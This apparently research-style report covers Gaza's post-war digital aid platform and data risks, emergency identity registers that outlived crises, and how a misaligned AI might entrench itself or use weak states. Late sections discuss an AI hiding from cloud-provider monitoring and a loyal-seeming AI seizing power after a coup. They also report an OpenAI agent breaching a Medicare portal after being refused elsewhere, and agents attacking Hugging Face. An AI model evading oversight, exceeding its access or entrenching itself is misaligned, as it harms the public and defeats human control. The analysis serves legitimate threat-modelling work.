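On 23 September 2026 the Board presented a six-month, $2.45 billion plan of 66 projects. *Can the Board of Peace turn its Gaza recovery plan into reality?* (Gornall, 2026) reports that the Palestinian committee drafted it under the Board's supervision. The largest items the article lists are $400 million for insulated caravans and $275 million for clearing rubble and unexploded munitions. Hospitals would get $50 million, and the international force $140 million for recruitment, training and equipment.

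"Digital transformation" is one of the plan's six areas. The document covers all 66 projects in two pages, which leaves little room to explain who would own a database or how anyone could switch it off.

The plan is also small compared with the damage. The Board put the cost of physical reconstruction at $35.2 billion over the medium term, about 14 times the cost of the plan, with another $71.4 billion over the next ten years. It said the projects could begin "the moment funding and access allow".

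Neither condition had been met by early December. On 9 November, after flooding, the Board publicly asked Israel to let in winter supplies at once, according to JNS's *Board of Peace urges Israel to ‘immediately’ facilitate winter supplies for Gaza* (2026). Israel replied that more than 91,000 tents had already entered Gaza. Eight days later, the Board warned the Security Council that the ceasefire was at risk, according to Arab News' *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse* (2026).

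On 29 November Israel's cabinet approved the entry of a first pilot group from the international force. Mladenov told the Security Council the next day that the recovery programme was ready. But Israel's foreign ministry said no reconstruction would begin until Hamas had disarmed and the whole of Gaza was demilitarised, according to JNS's *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments, Kushner says* (2026).

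### Palantir at the coordination centre

The US military and the aid agencies already use digital systems for Gaza. The military opened its Civil-Military Coordination Center (CMCC) in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel, a week after the ceasefire. In February 2026 Jeffers said the CMCC would also be the Board's operational headquarters.

There is good evidence that Palantir's software is present at the centre. In November 2025, +972 Magazine reported seeing a seating chart with a place for a "Maven Field Service Representative". Maven is Palantir's military platform. Responsible Statecraft republished the report as *In new peace, US firms will help Israel spy on and target*, adding a US Army photograph of personnel in front of a monitor running Palantir software.

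The claim that Palantir tracks aid is less certain. In late February 2026, Drop Site News' *Palantir's AI Is Already Playing a Major Role in Tracking Gaza Aid* made the claim, relying on three unnamed diplomatic sources inside the centre. They said a Palantir representative sat in the room where staff watched aid convoys by drone, and fed data about convoys and distribution into the company's systems. Drop Site News could not establish which products were used for the tracking. It warned that Palantir's civilian and military products can exchange data, so convoy routes could in theory reach targeting software, but did not show that this had happened.

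Palantir did not respond to either outlet. In an earlier reply about Gaza, it denied any relationship to the programmes its critics had named and said it was proud to support other Israeli defence work. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds* dates that reply to 2025, before the report on aid. In August 2026, Intelligence Online's *Barbaricum, les petites mains de Palantir pour épauler le renseignement sur Gaza* reported that Palantir also supplied the platform for a joint US-Israeli military intelligence centre in Kiryat Gat, where a contractor's employees operated the software.

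The CMCC has little power. Diplomats told Reuters in May that it could neither enforce the ceasefire nor ensure that aid got in, according to Ynet's *US to close flagship Gaza mission as Hamas tightens grip*. They expected Washington to fold it into the international force. The Board denied that the CMCC was closing, and it was still operating in late August, when Israel was considering expelling British officials from it, according to The Yeshiva World's *Israel May Expel UK Officials From Gaza Coordination Center*.

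Software that tracks trucks but doesn't decide where they go can take few actions, and aid agencies tracked their convoys long before Palantir arrived. The software should therefore be fairly easy to remove if those agencies are still in Gaza. Israel had announced a ban from March 2026 on dozens of them, including Doctors Without Borders and Oxfam, under rules requiring groups to hand over their employees' names. The groups said this exposed Palestinian staff to retaliation.

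### Faster aid and exposed data

The US military says a shared platform speeds up aid. According to JNS's *US-led center says 30,000-plus aid trucks have entered Gaza*, the general in charge of the CMCC's humanitarian work said the platform let everyone settle priorities and solve problems in real time. Kitchens were serving an estimated 1.6 million hot meals a day, 140% more than in September 2025. The Board later claimed that the share of aid diverted from its intended recipients had fallen from 90% to less than 1%, according to Israel National News' *Trump administration to close Gaza monitoring center in Israel*.

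These figures do not measure what the software contributed. The ceasefire began after September 2025, so deliveries would probably have risen from that month's level even if the staff had used paper lists.

Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur for the occupied Palestinian territory, told Drop Site that the UN already had a system for delivering aid according to humanitarian principles. She called the parallel system, which includes companies like Palantir, a "monstrosity". A diplomat who attended meetings at the CMCC said it was erasing the distinction between delivering aid and killing by drone.

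But the UN's own records were also exposed in June 2026, when a cyberattack on the World Food Programme revealed names, identity numbers, phone numbers and locations from about 600,000 households in Gaza, according to *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026). Gaza has about two million people, so that would be nearly every family. Nhando argues that none of them could meaningfully consent to the collection of their data, because they needed the food.

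### The committee's platform

Liran Tancman, an Israeli technology entrepreneur, described the committee's digital plans at the Board's first meeting in February 2026. He said the committee was building a "secure digital backbone" and an open platform for electronic payments, financial services, online lessons and health care. He also said a logistics system, which he compared to Amazon's, would help Palestinians start businesses and import goods. Tancman expected lower prices, faster growth and an end to corruption, and he said users would stay in control of their data.

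The Turkish broadcaster Anews gives some reasons for distrust. Tancman served in Israeli military intelligence and helped found the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which ran food distribution sites for several months in 2025. According to Drop Site News, more than 2,600 Palestinians were killed while seeking food in that period. Tancman also helped develop the idea of biometric checks for aid recipients, according to a report that Anews cites. Human Rights Watch and the UN criticised the foundation's approach for turning food sites into places where Israel could gather intelligence.

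His promise about data does not settle who would control the servers, which is the most important question. Users can have full control over who sees their medical records while a foreign company controls the servers that a later government would need.

Tancman also said the committee wanted a tax-free system. That would please traders, but a future government would need revenue to take over the platform. Without taxes, Gaza could hardly pay the growing share of its own costs that Fearon and Laitin recommended.

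### Proposals for screened compounds

The harshest plans exist only in proposals and leaked documents. +972 Magazine described "Alternative Safe Communities" that would house about 25,000 people in the part of Gaza that Israel occupies. Fences, cameras and military posts would surround the communities. Israel wanted its security agency, the Shin Bet, to approve each resident, mainly by checking whether the person or their relatives had ties to Hamas. Israeli officials also proposed barring residents from leaving.

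A test like that could exclude many people. Hamas has run Gaza's public services since 2007, so hundreds of thousands have some link to it through jobs in hospitals, schools or the police. The magazine suggested that Palantir and Dataminr, which monitors social media, could help map such links. It based this on what their products can do and found no contract for the work.

Hassan describes three leaked documents that set out a similar plan to move tens of thousands of people to compounds near Rafah. She warns that Palestinians might have to give up their property rights to the Board before moving, and that life in the compounds could push them to emigrate. Trump has said that nobody is expelling Palestinians. In Hassan's view, the Board appears to be drawing on the documents in its work, but that does not establish that it will carry out the plan.

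### Rules for civilian AI after a war

International efforts to regulate AI in conflict have focused on weapons. Two UN General Assembly resolutions and a political declaration call for human control and accountability in military AI, though none is legally binding. Beselga argues in *Beyond the Battlefield* (Just Security, 2026) that systems that decide who gets welfare have received much less attention, even though their mistakes can discredit a peace settlement.

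Beselga's main example is Sisbén, the classification that determines who can get social assistance in Colombia. It became central to welfare after the 2016 peace agreement. Earlier versions relied mostly on surveys of living conditions. The fourth version added algorithms that estimate a family's poverty from other data, such as credit histories and telecommunications records. People can appeal, but they know too little about the criteria to argue their case well. The government limited what it disclosed partly because applicants had misreported information to qualify, and Beselga accepts that this was a real problem.

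Colombia at least had an elected government that could change Sisbén and courts that could review it. Palestinians last elected a parliament in 2006, and the committee for Gaza would not answer to any elected body when it started work.

It may also be unclear whether civilian or military rules apply in Gaza. A regulator could put software designed for the battlefield in either category if it is used to track flour. Viveros Álvarez (2026) argues in *Piercing the Veil* that separate civilian and military regimes for AI are untenable now that war and peace are so hard to tell apart.

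AI can also enter aid work without a government decision. In a survey that Nhando cites, 93% of 2,539 aid workers had used AI tools, but only 22% worked for organisations with a formal AI policy.

### Where entrenchment would begin

Identity records would probably come first, because most other services depend on being able to identify people. Palestinians in Gaza already have identity numbers. A platform that used them would be easier to replace than one that issued its own, since every clinic, bank and school that adopted the new numbers would have to change again if the platform were replaced.

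The committee's payment platform could become hard to replace even faster than mobile money did in Somalia, where people adopted it by choice. If the committee paid aid and wages only through the platform, most people in Gaza would need an account within weeks.

Decisions about eligibility would be the hardest to undo. If the Board took over one family's land and gave another family a home on it, both would have a claim under the next government, and switching off the software would not settle the dispute. The new residents would have a reason to defend the system, as did people who won land in Taliban courts.

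Appeals could correct some mistakes before they became permanent. If a system made decisions about 600,000 households and got 2% of them wrong, 12,000 households would be affected. If each appeal took an hour, ten officials could hear them all in about eight months. That delay is manageable for a housing programme but far too long for food, so people would need to keep receiving food while they appealed.

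None of the announced plans would put an AI in charge of these decisions. But Ukraine added AI agents to Diia when millions of people were already using it, and Gaza's platform could develop in the same way. An agent added to a system that already handled payments, health care and imports might be able to act in all three areas from its first day. The people who built the platform would have decided who controlled its servers before the agent was added.

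### Signs that a later government could remove it

The end of the Board's mandate would not by itself remove its software. Hassan doubts that the Board will outlast Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029, and thinks Israel may then take back the administration of Gaza. Whoever takes over would also want the records. Outsiders could look for several safeguards before that happened:

- The Board publishes its software contracts. They make a future elected government the owner of the records and let it cancel without a penalty.
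- A Palestinian institution holds a complete copy of the records in a common format, and its staff have used the copy to restore a working service.
- People can still use cash and competing payment services.
- Everyone refused help gets a written reason and can appeal to a person.
- Auditors can check that nobody passes aid records to an army or intelligence service.
- The platform's legal authority expires unless an elected body renews it.

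The best test would be to turn the platform off in one district for a week. If the committee could do this and people still got their food and wages, a later government could probably manage without the platform. The second copy of the records would create its own risk, as the attack on the World Food Programme showed, and Gaza's institutions may not be able to protect the copy alone.

Nearly all of this is untested because of delays. The wait gives the Board time to negotiate better contracts, but it also keeps people in tents, and people in tents can hardly refuse a system that offers them a caravan. If the committee entered Gaza in mid-2027, it would have about six months to register people and start payments before the UN mandate ended, unless the Security Council extended it.

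## Emergency identity systems that outlived the emergency

Gaza's planned platform would have to begin by registering people, as most emergency systems do. What happened to earlier registers has varied widely. Britain issued identity cards to its whole population in 1939 and abolished them seven years after the war ended. Iraq began registering families for food when the UN imposed sanctions in 1990, and it still uses the register more than two decades after the sanctions ended. In Afghanistan, the Taliban now issue the electronic identity card introduced by the government they overthrew.

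### Afghanistan's databases

*U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban* (Bajak, 2021) reports that the databases the United States and its allies built for Afghanistan cost hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades. Donors had practical reasons for building them. Fingerprints made it harder for commanders to claim pay for nonexistent soldiers, and for Taliban members to join the police. The World Bank also praised identity records for helping women register land and get bank loans.

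The table combines Bajak's figures with those in Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, which drew on interviews with judges, UN staff and US officers.

| System | Coverage in 2021 | Contents | Taliban access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics agency, including the e-Tazkira identity card | About 9 million people | Fingerprints and iris scans; the card's records add religion, ethnicity and profession | Yes |
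| Security forces' biometric database (AABIS) | 8.5 million records | Fingerprints, iris and face scans | Disputed |
| Army and police payroll (APPS) | More than 700,000 people | Over 40 items each, including relatives | Disputed |
| Civil service | 420,000 employees | Fingerprints, iris and face scans | Yes, according to Bajak |
| US military database (ABIS) | At least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Fingerprints, iris scans, photographs | Partial, through captured scanners |
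| Supreme Court payroll | All judges and their families | Biometrics, home addresses, cars | Judges believe so |

Biometric Update, a trade news site, gives a lower figure for the payroll, about half a million records. The numbers for the US military's database vary much more. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Do no harm?* (2021) repeats a report that the Taliban had seized US tools and systems intended to hold data on 80% of Afghans. The 80% figure was the Pentagon's target, whereas 2.5 million people would be only about 6% of the population.

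The Taliban probably did not get all these records intact, although it is often said that they did. The chief engineer of the Pentagon's biometrics office told Bajak that the whole AABIS database had been wiped before the US withdrawal. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff lost access to the payroll a week before Kabul fell. Technology officers and a senior employee of the company that managed the payroll had told him they believed the US government had taken the servers out of the country.

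In *The Independent Policy Review*, a report for the British government, Rimmer (2025) wrote instead that all the former government's biometric details "are believed to have transferred to the Taleban". The review cites a magazine article from August 2021 for its details of both disputed databases, and it does not discuss the reported wiping. The engineer was in a better position to know, though he also had a reason to reassure people.

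The captured scanners also pose a risk, though a smaller one. US personnel told Human Rights Watch that a handheld device could store several thousand profiles, including which US agency a person worked for. The US Army began using a replacement in May 2026. Biometric Update's *US Army’s new battlefield biometrics system raises security, data retention questions* reports that procurement records do not describe how the new devices would protect data if they were captured while offline. The military can keep the biometric records for more than a century.

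### Documented and feared harm

The best-documented harm came from ordinary personnel files. Human Rights Watch's *No Forgiveness for People Like You* (2021) documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the eleven weeks after the Taliban takeover. It reported that the Taliban used the old government's employment records to find people to arrest and execute. They also told surrendering soldiers to register for a letter guaranteeing their safety, then detained and killed some of those who came.

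There is less evidence that the Taliban used biometrics. A former commander said the Taliban scanned his irises and fingerprints in November 2021 and told him they would kill him if they confirmed he had been in the military. They found no match and eventually released him. Judges reported that fingerprints had exposed a colleague trying to renew his passport, but they knew this only from messages in a Telegram group. As early as 2016, journalists described Taliban fighters using scanners to identify soldiers among bus passengers. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* notes that nobody knows where the fighters got the data.

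Much of what people feared is harder to establish. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* reported that some Afghans were still in hiding a year after the Taliban takeover because they believed their data would identify them. Others had protected themselves in advance by concealing their occupations. One deputy commander had registered for his identity card as a farmer, and five of the six judges interviewed by Human Rights Watch had not given their profession.

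In 2025 Rimmer assessed a British leak of data on about 18,800 people who had applied to move to the UK, and on their relatives. He found little evidence that the Taliban intended a campaign of retribution, and concluded that one more list would add little because the Taliban already had many records and neighbours usually knew who had worked for whom. His findings were convenient for a government that wanted to end an expensive resettlement scheme, but in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghan data breach and resettlement schemes* (2026) he denied that anyone had steered him. He also said that he could not corroborate one witness's account of a deliberate campaign of killings.

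Other evidence is more worrying. The EU asylum agency's *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces* cites a survey of 350 Afghans affected by the leak, 21 of whom said that the Taliban had killed relatives because of it. Lighthouse Reports' *Hunted by the Taliban* verified at least 110 killings of former security personnel since 2023. Three former special-forces soldiers told its reporters that the Taliban had tortured them for colleagues' contact details, which suggests that the old databases may identify soldiers but not show where they are now.

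The Taliban may be filling that gap. Local reports without independent confirmation, carried by the Iranian news agency ABNA, describe a team in Kandahar that phones former soldiers from prepared lists and asks about their homes, jobs and travel. The lists reportedly cover at least 3,400 people in five districts, and the team includes the office that issues identity cards.

### The identity card under the Taliban

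The Taliban only briefly paused the e-Tazkira, Afghanistan's electronic ID card. They have issued about 12 million of the nearly 18 million cards so far, according to Radio Azadi, the Afghan service of Radio Free Europe. Khaama Press' *More Than 800,000 Electronic ID Cards Distributed in Afghanistan* reports that the cards still carry the emblem of the former republic.

Afghans increasingly need the card to get a passport, a SIM card or a bank account, which creates a different kind of harm for people without the card. Biometric Update's *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers* reports that more than 86% of the 6.1 million Afghans who have returned from Pakistan and Iran since September 2023 are undocumented. Without an identity card, they can struggle to get health care or prove that they own a house. Women may also need a male guardian's permission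 to apply, and they received only 27% of the cards issued in the first half of the current Afghan year.

### Biometrics in aid

Aid agencies started collecting Afghans' biometric data before the Afghan state did. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, tested iris recognition on refugees in the Pakistani city of Peshawar in 2002, according to Biometric Update. A scan can stop someone from collecting the same payment twice, and it works for people who have lost their papers.

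Aid agencies have a problem with theft. In June 2019 the World Food Programme suspended part of its aid to areas of Yemen held by the Houthi rebels, who it said were diverting food. The Houthis had resisted its biometric registration, and aid resumed after they accepted it that August. But an agency may not control who sees the data later. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had passed UNHCR's data on Rohingya refugees to Myanmar, the country they had fled. UNHCR said it had asked the refugees for consent, but many of those interviewed said they had not understood what they were agreeing to.

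The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a more cautious policy in 2019. When it uses biometrics to hand out aid, it can store the data on a card that the recipient keeps, instead of in a central database. A new ruler who seized its office would then find no collection of fingerprints. But the agency also can't check whether the same person has registered twice under different names.

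### Iraq's ration register

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the UN imposed a trade embargo four days later. Within days Saddam Hussein ordered his trade minister to work out how to ration the country's food, according to The Seattle Times' *Food for thought* (2003). The ministry listed every household and gave each one a card, which the family took to a local agent each month for flour, rice and other basics.

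By 2004 Iraqis were also using their ration cards as identification for passports and marriage licences (Los Angeles Times, 2004). Iraq needed a voter list quickly for its first election after the US invasion and had no recent census. IRIN's *Ration Cards to be Basis for Electoral Register* (2004) reported that UN officials had checked the ration database and judged it at least 95% accurate. Voters then had six weeks to check their entries, although 15% of the registration centres never opened, according to UN figures.

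In polls taken for the occupation authorities, more than eight in ten Iraqis approved of using the ration card to decide who could vote. But some feared they would lose their food if they didn't vote. A garage owner in Baghdad, who was made to sign for his voter registration when he collected his ration, told Inter Press Service that he would vote because his family would starve if the government cut it. He couldn't be sure that people who stayed home would go unpunished, though officials may never have intended to punish them.

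The foreign governments that ended the sanctions kept the rationing system. USAID's *Accomplishments* reports that the US aid agency contributed more than $425 million in food and cash and helped run the database for 26 million people. The National Democratic Institute, a US organisation that supports elections, says Iraq's voter list was based on the ration list from 2005 onwards.

Iraq came close to ending the rations in November 2012, when the cabinet decided to replace them with a small monthly cash payment. Clerics and rival politicians objected that traders would raise food prices, and the cabinet backed down within days. The government has found it easier to change the register than to abolish it. The ration card stopped serving as an official identity document in 2010, and PUKMEDIA's *Iraq Blocks 1.85 Million Names from Food Ration Cards Amid Digital Overhaul* reported in 2025 that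 an electronic version was 85% complete.

### Britain's identity card

Britain had already tried a national register in the First World War and dropped it in 1919. People had little reason to report a change of address, so the records soon went out of date. Sylvanus Vivian, the official who planned the next one, wanted to give it what he called "parasitic vitality" by tying it to something people needed. In 1939 that was food, and anyone who wanted a ration book had to be on the register.

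Parliament passed the National Registration Act in September 1939, and enumerators went from house to house at the end of the month. The government said it needed the register for conscription, security and rationing. Thirty-nine government agencies were using it by 1950. People showed their identity cards to collect parcels or withdraw savings at the post office, and the police routinely asked motorists for them.

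In December 1950 a constable named Harold Muckle stopped Clarence Willcock, a dry-cleaning manager and Liberal politician, for speeding in north London. Willcock refused to show his identity card or bring it to a police station. The magistrates convicted him but did not punish him for the refusal, and he appealed.

He lost in *Willcock v Muckle* (1951), where seven judges held that the Act was still in force because the government had never formally declared an end to the emergency it was passed for. But Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, criticised the police for routinely demanding cards. He said that Parliament had passed the Act for security, and that using it for other purposes turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers. The police in London then asked for cards less often.

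Newspapers took up the case, and members of the British Housewives' League burned their documents outside Parliament in protest. The Conservatives won the election in October 1951, and in February 1952 the health minister announced that people no longer had to carry a card. The government expected to save about £500,000 a year.

Abolition ended the police's right to demand identity cards, which people had hated, but Britain kept the register. The National Health Service, founded in 1948, had built its patient records on the register and kept using it and its numbers, though hardly anyone noticed. Food rationing continued until 1954 without identity cards.

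### Singapore's contact-tracing app

Singapore shut down its pandemic system, TraceTogether, more quickly. The app, launched in March 2020, recorded which users had been near each other. Ministers promised that officials would use the data only to trace infections. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could also demand the data for criminal investigations. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime.

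Singapore's government wound the app down in February 2023 and said it had deleted the data, apart from records connected with a murder case. Singapore's press and opposition are weaker than Britain's, so this case shows that a system can end without a campaign like the one Willcock inspired. By then the app had lost its purpose, and nobody depended on it for food or wages.

### The ratchet argument

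In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economist Robert Higgs argued that government grows like a ratchet. In a crisis, people demand that the government act, and it takes new powers. When the crisis ends, it gives up only some of them. Officials and businesses that benefit from the new programmes defend them, courts have accepted new precedents, and the public has got used to a larger state. Government is therefore already larger when the next crisis begins.

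A crisis's lasting effect on the size of government is the difference between its size afterwards and the size it would have reached without the crisis. Suppose spending rises from 10% of national income before a war to 40% during it, then falls to 18% afterwards. If it would have reached 15% without the war, the war accounts for only three of the eight extra points.

The main difficulty with the argument is that nobody can observe what would have happened without war. Government grew almost everywhere in the twentieth century as incomes rose, populations aged and voters demanded pensions. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest governments relative to its economy.

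Karen Rasler and William Thompson tested a related claim in *War Making and State Making* (1985), using long records of spending and taxation in Britain, the United States, France and Japan. They found that the great global wars tended to raise both permanently, while smaller wars mostly had temporary effects or none. This supports Higgs for the largest crises. But an identity register costs little compared with an army, so a government could keep one for decades without a visible change in its budget.

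Researchers also pay far more attention to systems that survive. If governments create 100 emergency registers and abandon 90, a researcher who studies only the registers in use today will see the ten survivors and may conclude that such systems never go away. Britain's first register is much less well known than its second, and few people will study the dozens of contact-tracing apps that have closed since the pandemic. The cases here can suggest why a system lasted, but they can't be used to estimate how likely emergency systems are to last.

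### What made removal possible

Whether people could keep the benefit without the system mattered more to the system's survival than how many official users it had. Britain abolished its identity card even though the register had 39 official users. British shops could hand over rationed food without seeing the card, so the public lost nothing when it was abolished. In Iraq, the register determined who got the food, and replacing the ration with cash meant asking poor families to trust that the cash would arrive and keep its value.

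Cost was not decisive either. Britain saved only a modest sum by abolishing its card, while Iraq went on paying for food for most of its population. Organised opposition mattered, but people could also organise to keep a system, as Iraqis did. Britain's courts upheld the law, but the judges' criticism helped end the card because newspapers could print what they said and voters could replace the government a few months later.

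Afghanistan had none of this after August 2021. The Taliban faced no elections or independent courts, and they had crushed the press. They also had the same uses for an identity card as the previous government, and some worse ones.

In Afghanistan, only the Americans seem to have removed data effectively. They wiped one database and perhaps took another, because they had access to the systems from abroad and acted before the capital fell. A foreign company hosting an AI service would have the same power to remove it. The Afghan databases also depended on people to maintain them. According to a source who spoke to Human Rights Watch, the Taliban detained two senior staff members to make a contractor keep maintaining one captured system, but the company refused. An AI that could maintain itself would not depend on a contractor who could refuse.

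A misaligned AI built into a national register might therefore be at little risk from a coup or a lost war, because the next ruler would probably want to keep the register. The AI would be harder to remove from a platform like Gaza's, if that became the only source of aid and wages, than from a service like Diia.AI, which has a substitute. Citizens with no substitute might not let their government switch the system off, as Iraq's government found with the rations.

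## Whether a weak state is a useful target

To take over the world, an AI that controlled one poor country would have to use that control to gain power over the countries with large armies and most of the world's chips. The gangs, ship registrars and administrators who established themselves in weak states offer little evidence about this step, because few of them had ambitions that large.

### The stepping-stone argument

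In 2026 some writers argued that AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize a government, will happen first in countries that use advanced AI without building it. AI companies design their safeguards around the laws and politics of their home countries, so a model that refuses to help with a coup in Washington might still help with one abroad. These writers cite Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over mass surveillance, in which they say the company insisted on protection for Americans but not for foreigners.

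Companies from powerful countries have been involved in political conflicts in weaker states. A dispute over the United Fruit Company's land in Guatemala helped bring about the CIA-backed coup of 1954. More recently, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia track opposition leaders, which Huawei denied.

On this view, the danger then spreads. Plotters learn which methods work where safeguards are weak and use them in richer countries, and the new rulers vote with their foreign backers in international bodies.

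The coup in Guatemala suggests that methods that work against one country may not work against another. The CIA reused many of the same people and ideas against Cuba in 1961, and the landing at the Bay of Pigs collapsed within three days. Che Guevara had been living in Guatemala during the coup, and Cuba's new rulers had learned from it. An AI-enabled coup in a poor country would similarly give richer countries a warning, if they recognised what had happened.

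These coups would put people in power, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how one could become an AI takeover. Plotters might rely on an AI system that only pretended to be loyal to them, and after their coup succeeded, the system could take power for itself. Abungu and colleagues think some autocrats may prefer AI to human enforcers, which would make them especially vulnerable to such a betrayal.

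### Signatures and votes

An AI could rent land for the kind of headquarters Karnofsky describes without capturing a government, as the scam syndicates did in Myanmar. A friendly government could help it buy weapons by signing end-user certificates. Arms exporters usually ask for these certificates, in which the buyer's government promises not to pass the weapons on. UN investigators reported in 2000 that UNITA, an Angolan rebel army under an arms embargo, had bought weapons with certificates from Zaire and Togo.

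An AI might get restricted chips the same way, which would help with what poor countries lack most. But a country with no data-centre industry would attract attention if it ordered the 6,700 chips that a 10 MW site could run.

An AI would not need to capture a state just to find lax rules. According to an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, at least 33 countries have passed binding AI laws, and companies with high-risk systems are already looking for the most lenient jurisdiction. As many as 160 UN members may have no such law.

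A captured state would have one of 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, and most of the assembly's resolutions are not binding. It would have more influence in a body that decides by consensus, where a single member can block a decision. Since 2009, Pakistan has blocked talks in the Conference on Disarmament on a treaty to stop the production of nuclear-weapons material. A captured state could stall an AI treaty in the same way, at least until other governments moved the talks elsewhere, as they did to ban landmines in 1997.

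### Where the chips are

Forethought expects the most dangerous coup to come in the country that leads in AI, which is now the United States and could possibly be China later. Very fast progress in AI might give that country extreme dominance, so whoever seized its government could control the rest of the world. Someone who wanted that control would therefore do best to start there. The same goes for a misaligned AI, which would probably already be running on an American or Chinese company's servers.

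Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the combined computing performance of the AI supercomputers it tracked and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. These shares are rough, because Epoch's data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total and other countries have built data centres since. But they would have to be very wrong for fragile states to be a major source of compute.

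An AI agent operating in a poor country may run on servers in a rich one. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, note that the most advanced models run through a small number of cloud providers. A provider could notice unusual traffic and cut the agent off. They also found that an agent leaves fewer signs for outsiders to detect when it runs on local machines, which is probably the best reason for an AI to want its own servers in a place no inspector visits. It would lose most of its computing power by moving to them.

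Some dangerous projects, such as a biological weapons laboratory, need privacy more than chips, but even these may not need a weak state. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in Tokyo's subway in 1995, had earlier bought a sheep station in Western Australia. Investigators found evidence that it had tested the gas on sheep there. Australia had a capable government, but the station was far from its nearest neighbours.

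### Cutting off or invading a small state

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that a rogue AI would depend on: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Gruetzemacher thinks it would need all five to operate worldwide, although some might be enough for it to survive in one region. Governments could start by isolating particular systems, then cut networks and deny the AI compute. As a last resort, they could shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

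Foreign governments could do much of this to a small country with little harm to themselves, though the people cut off would suffer, as they did around Myawaddy. Shutting down the data centres of northern Virginia would disrupt business around the world. But when a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's only international internet cable in January 2022, the repair took five weeks and hardly anyone elsewhere noticed.

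Strong states can also invade weak ones. The United States invaded Panama in December 1989, and its ruler, Manuel Noriega, surrendered two weeks later. Nobody could do that to the United States or China. Stopping an AI that has spread across borders may require governments either to cooperate or to violate each other's sovereignty, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges, and a small state's sovereignty is easier to violate.

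Countries that are able to intervene may still be unwilling to. Nobody invaded Karen State to close its scam compounds, even though the compounds took billions of dollars from foreigners. Foreign governments might also leave an AI alone for years if it did only moderate harm abroad. Gruetzemacher warns that even if troops seized the AI's servers, dormant copies might survive on devices elsewhere.

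An AI that tried to run a broken country would also have trouble keeping control of it and could lose resources in the attempt, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in Afghanistan. The Soviet Union left after nine years and some 15,000 military deaths. The United States later spent about $145 billion over two decades on rebuilding the country, and the government it had supported fell as American troops withdrew.

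However, these failures matter mainly to an AI that needs a working economy or a willing population. An AI that needed only a fenced site and a militia to guard it could ignore the rest of the country. United Fruit, for example, made money in Guatemala for decades even though the country was not well governed.

### The Medicare portal

A weak state is a better place to hide only if stronger states would notice an intruder. The best test of this so far comes from Australia.

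In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

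The OpenAI agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed others and created a small test file. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn’t accept no for an answer" (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, 2026). The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

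No Australian agency noticed the breach. OpenAI did not notice it until 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), when its security team found it in a review of billions of past runs. The team had begun the review partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived, and Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

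The government of a rich country had therefore missed the intrusion for about 12 weeks. OpenAI did not know about it either for nearly eight of those weeks, and for the other four it knew but had not told anyone in Canberra. Guinea took 12 to 15 weeks to learn that it had Ebola, and it also depended on an outsider to find out.

The comparison is unfair to Australia in one way, because the agent seems to have been in the portal for about an hour and broke nothing, while people in Guinea were dying. It isn't clear why the portal's defences didn't raise an alarm, because the government published the 18 recommendations from its review but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

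Australia responded better than Somalia once it knew about the problem. Services Australia had a security centre staffed around the clock and specialists who could test the flaw. The country's signals intelligence agency took charge of the investigation, and Prime Minister Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Somalia's government had not replied a week after someone reported the flaw in its new visa site. Two incidents are limited evidence, but they suggest that a strong state's advantage is more in responding to a security problem than in noticing it.

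In November Albanese announced plans for mandatory reporting and a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was voluntary, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A poorer country could copy the law, but a company might worry less about penalties there.

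### What the companies noticed

In another 2026 incident, agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

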